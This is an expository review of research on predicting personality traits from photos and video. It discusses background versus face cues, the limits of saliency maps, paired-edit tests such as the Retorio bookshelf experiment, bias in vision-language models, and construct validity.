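Ras and colleagues divided the data again, this time by video. They trained on 6,744 clips from 2,060 videos, chose the best version of each network on 1,580 clips from another 500, and tested it on 1,676 clips from the last 500. A little leakage may remain because about 180 channels supplied more than one video, so the network may already have seen the person in perhaps a tenth of the test videos.

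They then compared four kinds of input:

- The face alone, cropped and aligned so that the eyes, nose and mouth were always in about the same place.
- The background alone, for which they painted over the face with the average colour of the rest of the frame and cut out a square from the side of the frame farther from the face.
- The face and the background together, with a separate stream of the network for each.
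- The entire frame.

Each input went to three networks. Deep Impression was the visual half of the network that Güçlütürk and colleagues had studied. The other two were copies of ResNet18, a standard 18-layer design, one starting from random weights and the other from weights trained on ImageNet. The networks were judged by how well their predictions correlated with the workers' labels rather than on the lenient accuracy scale.

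To compare two correlations $r_1$ and $r_2$, they used the statistic

$$z = \frac{\operatorname{arctanh} r_1 - \operatorname{arctanh} r_2}{\sqrt{\dfrac{1}{N_1-3}+\dfrac{1}{N_2-3}}}$$

with $N_1 = N_2 = 1{,}676$. Because they tested three networks, they required a stricter significance level than usual, which corresponds to a $z$ of about 2.13 in either direction. The table compares each input with the face alone. A negative number means that the network did worse than with the face, and an asterisk marks a significant difference.

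| Input | Deep Impression | ResNet18, random start | ResNet18, ImageNet start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background | −6.83* | −5.08* | −3.71* |
| Face and background in two streams | −4.91* | −0.85 | −3.11* |
| Entire frame | −5.96* | −1.27 | +1.10 |

All three networks predicted the labels clearly less accurately from the background than from the face, but their predictions from the background still correlated with the labels far more than expected by chance. Adding the background to the face did not help any of the networks and made two of them significantly worse. Ras and colleagues, who had expected an improvement, conclude that networks mainly use the face and suggest that the background contains more noise than signal.

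### Whether the background adds anything

The two findings seem hard to reconcile. If the background predicts the labels, a network given both the face and the background should be able to use the background, or at worst ignore it. The background may contain no information about the labels that the face doesn't already provide, or the combined network may have used it badly.

The second is quite possible, because of how they built the combined network. They took the finished face and background networks, froze them, and trained only a final layer to join them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the face prediction correlates with the label at 0.5 and the background prediction at 0.3, and that the two predictions correlate with each other at 0.3. If the final layer gives the background $w$ times the weight of the face, the combined prediction correlates with the label at

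$$r(w) = \frac{0.5 + 0.3\,w}{\sqrt{1 + w^2 + 2(0.3)\,w}}$$

With the best weight, about 0.37, the combination reaches 0.52, slightly better than the face alone. With equal weights it reaches just under 0.50, and with twice as much weight on the background it falls to 0.44. All three combinations use the same information, so the drop in the experiment shows that the final layer weighted the two streams poorly for new videos. Whether the background could improve on the face alone remains open.

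The final layer probably gave the background too much weight because it learned from the same clips as the two frozen networks. A network that has seen 2,060 rooms a hundred times each can memorise many of them, which makes its predictions look far more reliable on the training clips than they are on new ones. Training the final layer on clips that neither network had seen would have avoided this.

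The entire-frame results do not have this problem, since the whole network could adjust. But two of the three networks had no earlier training and had to learn to find a small face in a busy picture from fewer than 7,000 clips, whereas in the face condition software had already found and aligned the face. The comparison is fairest for the network pretrained on ImageNet, which did best on the entire frame. This is the only result in the table that favours the background, and it is not statistically significant.

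The significance test makes real differences harder to detect because it assumes that the two correlations come from separate groups of clips, when both came from the same 1,676. If two networks make similar predictions for the same clips, most of the sampling error affects both correlations equally and cancels out of the difference. Kachur and colleagues used a test that allows for this when they compared traits in their own data. If the face and entire-frame predictions correlated with each other at 0.8, and each correlated with the labels at about 0.45, a test for dependent correlations would raise the $z$ from 1.10 to about 2.2, just past the threshold.

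But the calculation also assumes that the clips are independent, which errs in the opposite direction. The test set has more than three clips per video, and clips from the same video resemble each other, so the 1,676 clips provide less information than 1,676 independent observations would. If the errors within a video correlate at 0.5, the clips are equivalent to about 770 independent observations, and the 2.2 falls back to 1.5. Both corrections rest on guessed values. A reanalysis that resampled whole videos would account for both effects. Until someone does one, the best reading is that the entire frame may be slightly better than the face for a pretrained network.

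Another reason for caution is that Ras and colleagues, by their description, averaged the five trait predictions for each clip, averaged its five labels, and correlated the two averages. The dataset scores neuroticism in reverse, so a high average means that the workers formed a good overall impression of the person. Faces should predict this average well. When Güçlütürk and colleagues averaged the faces of the people who scored highest on each trait, all of the composites were brighter and had more positive expressions than those for the low scorers. Backgrounds may be more specific to particular traits. A shelf of books that raised only the openness label would move the average by a fifth as much, and a cue that raised one trait and lowered another could leave the average unchanged. Separate results for openness and conscientiousness would be a better test of whether rooms matter.

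### The body in the background crop

All of this may underestimate the background's effect, but the background-only result probably overestimates the effect of the room. Ras and colleagues removed the face and left the body, to test whether anything besides the face affects the predictions. The square they cropped from each frame is 256 pixels wide, or 55% of the frame's 465-pixel width. When the speaker sits in the middle, as many do, the square must include about half of them, with a shoulder, an arm, some hair and their clothes. The rectangle painted over the face also shows how large the face was, and so how close the person sat to the camera.

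The crop also keeps the lighting and picture quality. A good camera and a lamp make a person look better to strangers, and they also make a blank wall in the same video bright and sharp. A network could use that wall to predict the workers' impressions without recognising any objects.

A stricter experiment would remove the whole person, fill the gap with plausible background, and train a model on the edited images. If the correlation survived, the next step would be to test it separately among men and among women. If the predictions worked only when men and women were pooled, that would suggest that the room mostly reveals the occupant's sex, and that the workers' stereotypes about men and women account for the link to personality.

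### How occlusion and saliency maps work

Background-only experiments test whether the background contains information about the labels. They don't show whether a network trained on whole frames uses that information, since its output may depend only on the face. Occlusion and saliency maps address this by estimating how much each part of an image contributes to a trained network's output.

To make an occlusion map, Güçlütürk and colleagues placed a grey square of 10 by 10 pixels on a frame, ran the network again, and measured how much its five trait predictions changed. They repeated this across the frame, centring the square on every fourth pixel in each direction. The map colours each position by the size of the change.

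A saliency map replaces the squares with calculus. If $f$ is the network's score for a trait and $x_i$ the brightness of pixel $i$, then a tiny change $\delta$ in that pixel changes the score by about

$$\delta \cdot \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

The procedure that trains a network can also compute these derivatives for all pixels at once, and the map shows their sizes. Raw maps tend to be speckled, so several methods refine them. SmoothGrad, for example, averages the maps from many slightly noisy copies of the image. Class activation maps use the network's later layers instead of the image's pixels, so they show broad patches of colour.

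These maps are consistent with the finding by Ras and colleagues that the face provides most of the useful information. *Interpreting CNN Models for Apparent Personality Trait Regression*, another study of people talking to a camera, found the same. But a map shows only where the network responds. If the mouth lights up, the network may have responded to a smile, lipstick or the shape of the jaw, and each would mean it had learned something different.

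Occlusion also works poorly for features spread across the picture. A small grey square can hide a mug but not the colour of a room, the softness of the light or the blur of a cheap camera. Occlusion reveals little when two objects carry the same information. If a bookcase and a desk are each enough to raise a score, covering only one changes little, so both look unimportant.

Güçlütürk and colleagues covered entire regions of the frame, such as the eyes, the hair or everything outside the head. Covering the background raised extraversion scores and lowered conscientiousness scores on average. These changes are hard to interpret because the background region included clothes, arms and hands. A mostly grey frame is also unlike anything in the network's training data, so some of the shift may be a reaction to the strange image. They also tested the average change across all videos. If tidy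 rooms raise conscientiousness scores and messy rooms lower them, covering all the rooms could leave the average unchanged even though the rooms had affected every score. Conversely, a shift that was the same for everyone would change the average but not how people ranked.

### Planted shortcuts that the maps missed

To test how reliable such methods are, researchers need networks whose shortcuts they already know. For *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) built such networks by altering the training images of one class in sets of hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog photographs. In the hand X-rays, for instance, where the network had to identify the patient's age group, they could put a hospital's tag on every image of a child before puberty. Other networks learned from images with a striped pattern or a blurred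 background.

The researchers checked whether each network had learned the shortcut by adding the tag, stripes or blur to test images that it had assigned to other classes. If more than 85% of these images moved to the altered class, they counted the network as relying on the shortcut. They also trained normal networks, for which the figure was below 10%, and compared several methods' explanations of both kinds of network.

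Saliency maps highlighted the tag when the image contained it and the researchers knew where to look. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical to an ideal map highlighting only the tag, the maps for the hand X-rays scored between 0.65 and 0.81. But the maps of normal networks, which ignored the tag, also scored between 0.46 and 0.61 on the X-rays, and between 0.73 and 0.81 on the dog images. A highlighted background object is therefore weak evidence that the network uses it.

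The saliency methods did worse with blurred backgrounds. None reliably showed that a network depended on the blur, even when the researchers knew about it. This case is close to that of pictures of people, since phones, video-call software and expensive lenses all blur backgrounds. A network that had learned to link a blurred room with an organised speaker could easily produce a saliency map centred on the face.

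A shortcut is harder to detect when nobody suspects it and the developer has only ordinary images without the tag. In this case, three of the four saliency methods gave fairly different maps for the two kinds of network, with similarities of 0.32 to 0.42. Adebayo and colleagues do not take this difference as a sign that the maps contain a clue, because the false alarms were more pronounced. A developer also rarely has a clean network for comparison, and without one would not notice that a map looked slightly different.

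They then tried the methods on 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. The participants saw a dog classifier's predictions, with or without explanations, and rated how likely they were to recommend it, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Without a warning about possible shortcuts, the median rating for the faulty networks was 3 with every kind of explanation and 4 without explanations. The explanations may have made people a little more doubtful, but not enough to reject the networks. Participants who saw SmoothGrad explanations still gave a median of 3 after being warned.

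The only group to reject a faulty network, with a median of 2, had both the warning and a method called TCAV. Unlike a map, TCAV requires the user to supply example pictures of a concept, such as stripes. It then measures how strongly the network's output responds to that concept. This works for a visible shortcut that someone has already thought of. A researcher studying personality could supply pictures of bookshelves or plants and test each concept, but would learn nothing about any cue they left out.

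*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more hopeful. It proposes a way to compare how well all types of explanation detect unknown shortcuts, and concludes that some may be effective. The two results can both be right, because an explanation may differ measurably between a sound network and a faulty one without people noticing. The result with human users is more relevant to the personality maps, because there a few researchers judged pictures by eye.

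### Photographs with the scene removed at the source

Another approach starts from pictures with almost no background. *Genuine personality recognition from highly constrained face images*, by Anselmi, Noceti and colleagues, uses photographs that resemble passport photos. They show 997 people with neutral expressions, their hair back, and no make-up, glasses or jewellery. The researchers cropped the faces, converted them to greyscale, and used a network trained on ImageNet to predict each person's self-reported trait scores.

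They report mean squared errors from 0.54 (openness) to 0.77 (neuroticism) for the networks that predicted one trait each, and call the results very promising. Readers can't judge that without the variance of the scores, which the paper leaves out. The variance equals the mean squared error from always guessing the average. On a five-point questionnaire, a standard deviation of 0.85 would be unremarkable and would give a variance of 0.72, about the same as the network's error of 0.73 for extraversion.

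The paper offers a different comparison, its error of 0.27 for predicting a person's sex, a task it describes as easy. With 604 women and 393 men, always guessing the average gives an error of 0.24 if the sexes are coded as 0 and 1, and 0.96 if they are coded as −1 and 1. The network did worse than a constant guess even at this task if the paper used the first coding, but did well if it used the second. The paper doesn't state which it used, so the comparison doesn't help.

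Even these photographs contain at least one proxy for personality, which is the person's sex. Men and women in the sample differed on every trait except extraversion, with women scoring higher on neuroticism. When Anselmi and colleagues made activation maps for people whom the network had correctly rated as highly neurotic, the maps highlighted the jaw and the brow, which they note differ more between the sexes than any other part of the face. They think sex played only a minor role in the predictions, because training the network to predict it together with the traits brought no consistent benefit. But a network can infer sex from the jaw without being given the label. Training on women and men separately would have removed this possibility.

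Kachur and colleagues did train separately, and on far more people. They asked their volunteers for photographs with a neutral expression, good light and no make-up. Software then discarded pictures with expressive faces or tilted heads, and people removed obvious fakes, leaving 31,367 of the 77,346 photographs. The researchers divided the data by person, so the network was not trained on any pictures of the 1,245 people in the test group. This rules out the kind of leakage that affected First Impressions.

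The correlations with self-reported traits were highest for conscientiousness, at 0.36 for men and 0.34 for women, and lowest for openness, at 0.19 and 0.14. Because the room was cropped out, this is good evidence that a network can predict questionnaire scores better than chance without rooms or pets in the image. It doesn't show how much of the prediction comes from the face itself.

As Kachur and colleagues acknowledge, a cropped selfie still reflects the choices people make when they photograph themselves, and those choices can be informative about personality. In an experiment they cite, Naumann and colleagues (2009) had six raters judge the personalities of 123 people from a standard photograph and from a spontaneous one. The raters' accuracy on openness was 0.17 with the standard photographs and 0.35 with the spontaneous ones, while their accuracy on extraversion hardly changed.

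The network's predictions also suggest that it relied on a few general cues. Among women, the questionnaire scores for conscientiousness and openness were almost uncorrelated (−0.08), but the predicted scores correlated at −0.47. The network apparently treated some visible features as signs of both high conscientiousness and low openness. Kachur and colleagues suggest that consistent differences in picture quality could produce such patterns. Different photographs of the same person got similar scores, which could reflect the person's face or the phone and lighting that one person's photographs often share.

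Age might also explain some of the network's accuracy. The volunteers were between 18 and 60, and the study reports no adjustment for age. In the American data on land cover, age correlated with conscientiousness at 0.21. If that also held for these volunteers, and if the network's estimate of age from a face correlated with true age at 0.9, age alone would give a correlation of $0.9 \times 0.21 \approx 0.19$ with conscientiousness. That is more than half of the 0.34 correlation found for women, and about a third of the variance the network explained.

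*The reanimation of pseudoscience in machine learning and its ethical repercussions* objects that Kachur and colleagues treat predictive accuracy as evidence that facial structure and personality have a common cause. The objection fits their opening argument, which gives genes and hormones as reasons to expect a link, better than their discussion, where they say they cannot attribute all of the prediction to the shape of the face. Kachur and colleagues have published the predicted and observed scores of the 1,245 people in the test group. Anyone who also had those people's ages could calculate how much of the correlation remains after adjusting for age, without seeing the photographs.

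## Tests that change one visible thing and keep the person fixed

Kachur and colleagues could not say how much of their network's accuracy came from age, lighting or cameras, because all of these differ from one person to the next. A paired edit avoids this problem by scoring the same person twice. The tester takes an image $x_i$ of person $i$, makes a second version $x_i'$ that differs in one visible thing, such as a bookshelf on the wall, and runs the model on both. If $f$ is the model's score for a trait, the average effect of the bookshelf over $n$ people is

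$$\bar d = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(f(x_i') - f(x_i)\big)$$

The person's age, sex and face are the same in both versions, so they cannot explain a difference in the model's output. The edited image can also look like the model's usual input, unlike an image with a grey square over part of it.

Because effects in opposite directions cancel out in this average, testers often report the average size of the change as well, ignoring its sign.

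The number of people needed depends on how the tester makes the second version. Many models always return the same score for the same file, so if the tester edits the original file, a single pair is enough to show that the edit changed that person's score. Filming the person again adds noise, because posture and expression vary between takes. If two unchanged takes typically differ by 6 points on a scale of 100 (the standard deviation of the difference), then a gap of 8 points or more between two takes of one actress would occur by chance about one time in five. An average gap of 8 points over 25 people would be nearly seven times its standard error of $6/\sqrt{25} = 1.2$.

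A paired edit shows that the object moves the score. It doesn't show that the object explains the model's accuracy, which also depends on how common the object is and whether it has anything to do with the trait. Take an object that appears in a share $p$ of all pictures, raises the score by $d$ standard deviations, and has a correlation of $v$ with the measured trait. It contributes

$$d\,\sqrt{p(1-p)}\;v$$

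to the correlation between score and trait, which is cue use times cue validity, as in the lens model. With invented numbers, a bookshelf that raises the score by half a standard deviation, appears in 5% of videos and correlates at 0.2 with conscientiousness contributes $0.5 \times 0.218 \times 0.2 \approx 0.02$. A model with an overall correlation of 0.25 would owe less than a tenth of it to bookshelves. The same half a standard deviation could easily decide whether one applicant gets an interview. So a large effect in a paired test is compatible with the finding by Ras and colleagues that backgrounds added little to what networks could predict from faces.

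### The bookshelf behind the job applicant

Retorio, a Munich start-up, offered employers software that scored applicants on the Big Five from video interviews. The developers said the software built a behaviour-based profile from voice, language, gestures and facial expressions. In February 2021, journalists at the public broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk published a test of the software.

Bayerischer Rundfunk's *Blackbox Reporting* (2023), a guide to the broadcaster's methods, describes two experiments with several hundred clips in all. In one, an actress answered interview questions in different outfits, using the same words and style each time. In the other, video producers digitally altered recordings of a diverse group of people, one factor at a time. Inverse's *A bookshelf in your job screening video makes you more hirable* lists the main results.

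| Change | Person in the video | Effect on the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Glasses | white actress | less conscientious |
| Headscarf | white actress | much less neurotic |
| Darker video | Black woman | less agreeable, more neurotic |
| Picture or bookshelf in the background | Asian man | much more conscientious, much less neurotic |

The broadcaster's guide calls some of the differences considerable but gives no figures, so readers can't compare them with the normal variation between applicants.

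The bookshelf and the darker video are better evidence than the glasses and headscarf. For the first two, the producers edited existing recordings, so the man's words and expressions were identical in both versions. The actress had to perform again for each outfit, so her scores would have varied somewhat even without a change of clothes, and several takes in the same outfit would show by how much.

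The effect of darkening the video could come from making it look like it was shot on a cheaper camera or from making the woman's skin look darker. Repeating the edit on people with a range of skin tones would help to separate these explanations. The direction of the effect fits a model trained on strangers' impressions, since Güçlütürk and colleagues found that the average faces of high scorers in First Impressions were brighter.

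Inverse reported that changes to the sound had little effect on the scores, even though the developers listed the voice among their inputs. A paired test can also change something that ought to matter and check whether the score responds. MIT Technology Review's *We tested AI interview tools. Here's what we found* describes such a test of Curious Thing, which interviews applicants by phone. The candidate scored 8.5 out of 9 for English competency in a normal interview. When she answered every question by reading aloud from a German Wikipedia article, she still scored 6.

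### The company's reply

Retorio did not dispute the results. It told the journalists that its software takes such factors into account "just like in a normal job interview".

The reply is fair as a description of people, since the strangers who rated absent office workers also relied on the look of the room. But other people's use of a cue doesn't show whether the cue is valid, and the man in the video was equally conscientious with and without the bookshelf.

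The reply also conflicts with how Retorio sold the product. In *Does AI Debias Recruitment?*, Eleanor Drage and Kerry Mackereth of Cambridge's Centre for Gender Studies quote marketing in which Retorio claimed that its models were "blind to age, gender, or skin color" and removed human biases. In its *Template external applicant*, a letter for employers to send to applicants, Retorio promises an "unbiased assessment" and compares the software to a colleague who isn't influenced by gender, skin colour or dialect. Neither list includes glasses or bookshelves, but a headscarf is closely tied to gender, and darkening a video changes how dark someone's skin looks. Retorio also can't easily claim both that its models remove human biases and that they take a bookshelf into account because humans do.

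Retorio could have made a better defence by arguing that its software measures attributed traits. An employer hiring for a sales job may want to know what impression an applicant will make on customers, and a well-chosen background is part of that impression, so the software's sensitivity to the bookshelf would not be a fault. But this defence conflicts with the letter to applicants, which promises to reveal "what character is behind that resume", a claim about the person rather than the impression they make.

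Even if we accept this defence, software differs from an interviewer in ways that matter to applicants. An interviewer can notice that the books look like a video-call backdrop and ignore them, or ask about them. Interviewers also have different tastes, so an applicant who does badly with one may do better with the next. A software product applies the same rule to every applicant at every company that uses it.

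Christoph Hohenberger, a co-founder of Retorio, also told MIT Technology Review that he did not know the details of the journalists' methods, and that the software assists people and is not an automatic filter. Mark Gray, a customer, likewise described the score as one of many data points. Using the score this way limits the harm a wrong one can do, but a recruiter who sees only a high score for conscientiousness doesn't know that a bookshelf contributed to it and so can't correct for it. Retorio has since moved its emphasis away from hiring, and its *Frequently Asked Questions* now describes an AI coaching platform.

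### The Cambridge Personality Machine

Drage and Mackereth worked with six computer-science students to build a simple model that anyone could try on their own face. On the web page for the University of Cambridge's *Personality Machine*, they invite users to change the lighting, put on glasses or apply a filter and watch their Big Five scores change. Drage told BBC News that contrast, brightness and saturation all affected the scores (Vallance, *AI tools fail to reduce recruitment bias*). The University of Cambridge's *Claims AI can boost workplace diversity are spurious and dangerous, researchers argue* also lists facial expression, clothing and background, and says that the readings can be "radically different".

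Brightness is unusually easy to change on its own. A filter changes every pixel by a known rule and leaves the person and objects where they were, so any change in the score comes from the filter. Someone who puts on glasses may also tilt their head or move closer to the camera, which could affect the score too.

The demonstration is weaker as evidence about commercial products. Euan Ong, one of the students, called it a "toy version" of the models they believed companies were using, and a company with more data might have trained its model to ignore brightness. Developers can do this fairly easily by randomly brightening and darkening the training pictures. The Retorio test suggests that at least one product had not solved the problem, though bookshelves are harder to handle this way than brightness because developers would first have to recognize that bookshelves could affect the results.

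### Clothes, hair and glasses on generated faces

Image generators let researchers make paired edits to hundreds of fictional people. In *StylisticBias*, Kolli, Cavelius and colleagues (2026) generated 500 faces that varied in age, sex, ethnicity and build, all with a neutral expression and a plain white background. A second generator then made about 50 versions of each face, each with one change, such as a beard, a tattoo, glasses or different clothes. The researchers checked 90% of the images and regenerated the faulty ones. They also dropped changes that were hard to see or implausible, which left 34 attributes and 15,726 images.

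They gave the images to six fairly small vision-language models with freely available weights. For each image, the model had to choose one description from each of 25 pairs, such as "conscientious" and "careless". They repeated each choice twelve times, varying the wording order and random seed. If $\phi(x)$ is the share of answers in which the model chose the more favourable word for image $x$, an edit that turns $x$ into $x'$ causes a shift of $\phi(x') - \phi(x)$. A shift of 0.10 means the model chose the favourable word ten percentage points more often after the edit.

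Clothing changed the answers most. The median size of the shift was 0.167 for worn or torn clothes and 0.121 for formal business clothes, against 0.054 for messy hair. Glasses made the answers more favourable by about 0.035 on average. In the Retorio test, by contrast, the actress scored lower on conscientiousness with glasses on, although the 0.035 average covers all 25 judgements and not just conscientiousness.

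About 15 of the 34 attributes left after filtering produced nearly 80% of the total shift. If all 34 had mattered equally, any 15 would have produced 44%. The effects are concentrated, but less so than Kolli and colleagues imply when they take the result as a sign that a few cues drive most of the bias.

The models' judgements shifted most on style (by an average of 0.244 towards "stylish") and wealth (0.114 towards "wealthy"). Personality judgements shifted less, and those about honesty, loyalty and trustworthiness hardly moved on average. The shift in style is a minor fault at most, since new clothes can make a person more stylish. But even a small shift in conscientiousness is an error if the question is about the person's character, because a change of clothes doesn't affect it.

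The original pictures show only head and shoulders, but the clothing versions show the whole body, so each shift combines the effect of the clothes with the effect of the wider view, as Kolli and colleagues warn. Comparing two outfits with each other removes this problem because both pictures are full length. The last row of this table gives that comparison, calculated from the average shifts they report.

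| | Young | Middle-aged | Elderly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smart casual | +0.082 | +0.126 | +0.173 |
| Streetwear | −0.067 | −0.022 | +0.017 |
| Smart casual minus streetwear | 0.149 | 0.148 | 0.156 |

In Kolli and colleagues' comparison, the shifts for all eight clothing styles rose by similar amounts (0.065 to 0.091) from young to elderly people, and the gap between the outfits stayed at about 0.15. They conclude that age amplifies the effect of clothes, but if it did, streetwear should have hurt elderly people more than young people, and the gap should have grown. Something common to all the clothing pictures probably caused the rise, perhaps the full-length view, or perhaps that elderly faces started with less favourable answers and had more room to improve. The steady gap is good evidence that the clothes themselves matter, since the framing can't explain it.

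Every head-and-shoulders picture had the same white background, so the experiment tests the person's appearance but not rooms, pets or landscapes. It also measures only cue use, not accuracy, because the people are generated and have no questionnaire scores to compare the answers with.

### How forced choices distort the size of an effect

A language model assigns probabilities to its possible answers and then picks one at random. A setting called temperature controls how strongly it favours the likelier answer. If $z$ measures how far the model leans towards the favourable word, the probability of choosing it at temperature $T$ is

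$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z/T}}$$

Kolli and colleagues used a temperature of 0.2. Suppose an edit shifts the model's leaning slightly, moving $z$ from −0.1 to 0.1. At a temperature of 1, the model would choose the favourable word 52.5% of the time, up from 47.5%. At 0.2, the share would rise from 38% to 62%. But if the model already leans clearly one way and the edit moves $z$ from 2.0 to 2.2, the share at 0.2 stays at practically 100%, so the results no longer show the effect.

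Forced choices can therefore exaggerate an effect when the model is undecided and hide it when the model already has a clear preference. This is consistent with the results, in which about 68% of the shifts were close to zero and 18% were at least 0.25, averaged over the six models. Recording $z$ itself, which is possible with models whose weights are public, would measure effects more evenly.

Asking a model to choose between two pictures can distort the size of an effect even more. A model that would estimate one person's income at \$50,000 and another's at \$50,500 may pick the second every time, and the 100% win rate would not show that the estimates differ by only 1%.

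In *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) started with 48 photographs of people in six occupations. An image generator changed each face to represent ten combinations of ethnicity and sex, with instructions to leave the clothes, pose and background unchanged. The resulting benchmark allows a comparison of question formats. The questions were about income, education and how comfortable the model would feel approaching the person, so the results are more relevant to the method of paired editing than to personality.

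When Gemini 2.5 Pro had to choose which of two versions of a person earned more, it picked the same group more than 90% of the time in 79% of the pairings between groups. In a check that showed one picture at a time and offered salary brackets, the average answer was only about 13% higher for male faces than for female ones. For GPT-5, the format also changed the direction of the gender gap in education. It tended to pick the man as better educated when shown two pictures, but gave women higher education levels when shown one.

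The wording may have contributed to this. In the two-picture task, the instructions were to guess how people in society might judge the person, even if the judgement reflected a stereotype. The single-picture question had no such instruction. A model that has learned a stereotype well can answer the two-picture question without relying on the stereotype elsewhere.

### What happened when the background was cropped away

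Chen and colleagues also cropped their pictures, first to a medium view and then to a close-up of the face, and repeated the single-picture questions about salary and education. Cropping moderately affected individual answers. The gaps between groups kept the same direction and overall pattern, although some differences between ethnic groups changed in size.

Part of the effect on individual answers may be instability. When the researchers flipped pictures from left to right, which should not affect the answers, 18% of the salary answers and 9% of the education answers changed. Judging by the margins of error, this comparison covered about 80 pictures. The models were set to give their most likely answer, so random word choice can't explain the changes. A test of backgrounds needs this baseline because a model that changes its answers when a picture is flipped will also change some when it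 is cropped.

It is hard to judge how stable the group gaps were. Chen and colleagues measured them with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares two distributions of answers and can't exceed 1, and report that cropping usually changed it by no more than 0.03. Their main results list divergences as high as 18.43, so those figures must be scaled up, presumably by 100. If the 0.03 is not scaled, the change from cropping could be larger than about two thirds of the gaps. If it is scaled like the main results, the change is negligible.

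Other figures suggest that the surroundings do affect group gaps. For Gemini's salary answers, the scaled divergence for pictures of Black people was 3.9 in the edited photographs and 19.4 in an earlier collection of ordinary ones, where clothes and backgrounds varied freely. The divergences for men and women were also larger in the ordinary photographs. For education, though, the divergence for Black people was larger in the edited photographs (4.9, compared with 2.5 in the ordinary ones). The two collections also show different people, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the background.

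### Checking that an edit changed only one thing

Generators don't always follow instructions to leave the rest of a picture unchanged. Chen and colleagues compared versions of the same photograph and found an average pixel difference of 0.141 inside the face and 0.022 outside it. The changes were mostly in the face, but the generator also altered hair, collars and bits of background. In 12% of the versions, the facial expression differed from the usual one for that photograph. When the researchers excluded those versions and repeated the analysis of which person looked safer to approach, the groups' win rates correlated at 0.94 with the original ones. So changed expressions did not explain that result, but a test of agreeableness would need the same check, since a slight smile could easily have a larger effect than the intended edit.

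Pasting in a new background, such as a bookshelf, carries similar risks. The cut-out may leave a hard edge around the hair, and the light on the face may not match the new background. A model could respond to these flaws instead of the bookshelf.

*The Margin Knows the Background* (2026) describes a way to allow for this, using photographs of birds. The experiment placed birds on new backgrounds in 23,176 composite pictures, keeping each bird's position and size the same. Some swaps changed the type of background, such as from land to water, while control swaps used another background of the same type. Both kinds of swap involve cutting and pasting, so if the type of background has an effect, the first kind should produce a larger change.

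The margin measures how far a model favours the kind of bird it originally chose. For three image-recognition models, changing the type of background moved the margin 1.67, 1.56 and 1.39 times as much as a control swap did. Moving birds from their usual background to the other type also lowered accuracy in all twelve comparisons, so the type of background clearly mattered. But a control swap alone moved the margin 60% to 72% as much as changing the type did. Anyone who compared only land with water would have attributed all the movement to the type of background.

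The same control would also work for the test with the Asian applicant. Researchers could compare his score in front of the bookshelf with his score in front of a second plain wall, pasted in with the same editing software. A third version could replace the books with a blurred block of the same colours. If that raised his conscientiousness score as much as the bookshelf did, the scoring software would be responding to colour or contrast rather than to the books.

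## What accuracy shows about what a model has learned

A model's scores can match personality labels well even if the model has not learned to see personality in photographs. Most studies publish only how well the scores match the labels, and readers often take a good match to mean that the model has learned to do this. Testers can find out what changes a model's score by editing the input, for example by pasting a bookshelf into a video.

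### A rule about cats

Suppose that half the people on a photo site are introverts and half are extraverts, and that cats appear in 30% of the introverts' photographs and 10% of the extraverts'. A model answers "introvert" if it finds a cat and "extravert" if it doesn't. It is right about the 30% of introverts' pictures that show a cat and the 90% of extraverts' pictures that don't:

$$0.5 \times 0.30 + 0.5 \times 0.90 = 0.60$$

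Suppose a rule labels pictures with cats as introverts' and all others as extraverts'. If $i$ and $e$ are the shares of introverts' and extraverts' pictures with cats, and each group contributes the same number of pictures, the rule's accuracy is $\tfrac{1}{2} + (i-e)/2$. Its accuracy is quite different on sites where people have other posting habits.

| Site | Introverts' pictures with cats | Extraverts' pictures with cats | Accuracy |
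|---|---|---|---|
| First | 30% | 10% | 60% |
| Second | 20% | 20% | 50% |
| Third | 10% | 30% | 40% |

The numbers are invented, but 60% is an ordinary result in this field. Segalin and colleagues reported the same figure for most traits when they compared the top and bottom quarters of Facebook users. A model that recognised something about the people themselves, such as a guarded expression, might also score 60% on the first site, and no one could tell the two models apart by that score. A bigger test set wouldn't help. With 10,000 pictures from the first site, 60% is about twenty standard errors above chance, which rules out luck, but the model could still be relying on cats.

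Accuracy is more informative when split by content. Of those 10,000 pictures, 2,000 show a cat, and 1,500 of these come from introverts, so the rule is right on 75% of the cat pictures. It answers "extravert" for all of the other 8,000 and is right on 56% of them only because that is the share that come from extraverts. A model that had learned anything else about introverts would pick some of them out among the pictures without cats.

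Above-chance accuracy supports only the claim that something in the pictures correlates with the labels in the setting where the researchers collected both. Finding out what that something is requires other kinds of evidence.

### Construct validity

Psychologists faced this problem long before image models existed, because nobody can observe extraversion directly. They call such an attribute a construct. *Undesirable Biases in NLP* (2022) describes construct validity as the degree to which differences in scores correspond to differences in the construct. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) links reliability to random errors, which make repeated measurements disagree, and validity to systematic errors.

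The cat rule does poorly on both. It always gives the same photograph the same answer, but two random photographs from an introvert who posts cats 30% of the time will get matching answers only 58% of the time ($0.3^2 + 0.7^2$). Averaging over hundreds of photographs would fix this inconsistency but not the systematic error on the third site, where it would make the rule more consistently wrong.

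Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, brought these ideas to computational systems and divided construct validity into seven parts. *Gender Stereotype Reinforcement* (2020) restates several of them as plain questions, such as "What else is the measurement capturing?" For personality scores in particular, Bleidorn and Hopwood (2019), in *Using Machine Learning to Advance Personality Assessment and Theory*, use a similar list. Applied to photographs, it looks like this:

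| Property | Question about the score |
|---|---|
| Content validity | Do the cues belong to the trait as psychologists define it? |
| Reliability | Does another photograph of the same person give a similar score? |
| Generalisability | Does the score still work on other sites and for other groups? |
| Convergent validity | Does it agree with other measures of the same trait? |
| Discriminant validity | Does it stay apart from other traits, and from things like age or camera quality? |
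| Criterion validity | Does it predict the behaviour that the trait predicts? |
| Incremental validity | Does it add anything to what the user already knows? |

Accuracy measures only convergent validity. Novikov, Mararitsa and Nozdrachev (2021), in *Inferred vs traditional personality assessment*, reviewed 220 papers on predicting personality from digital records and found that most tested only this kind of validity. One paper examined discriminant validity, and none examined incremental validity.

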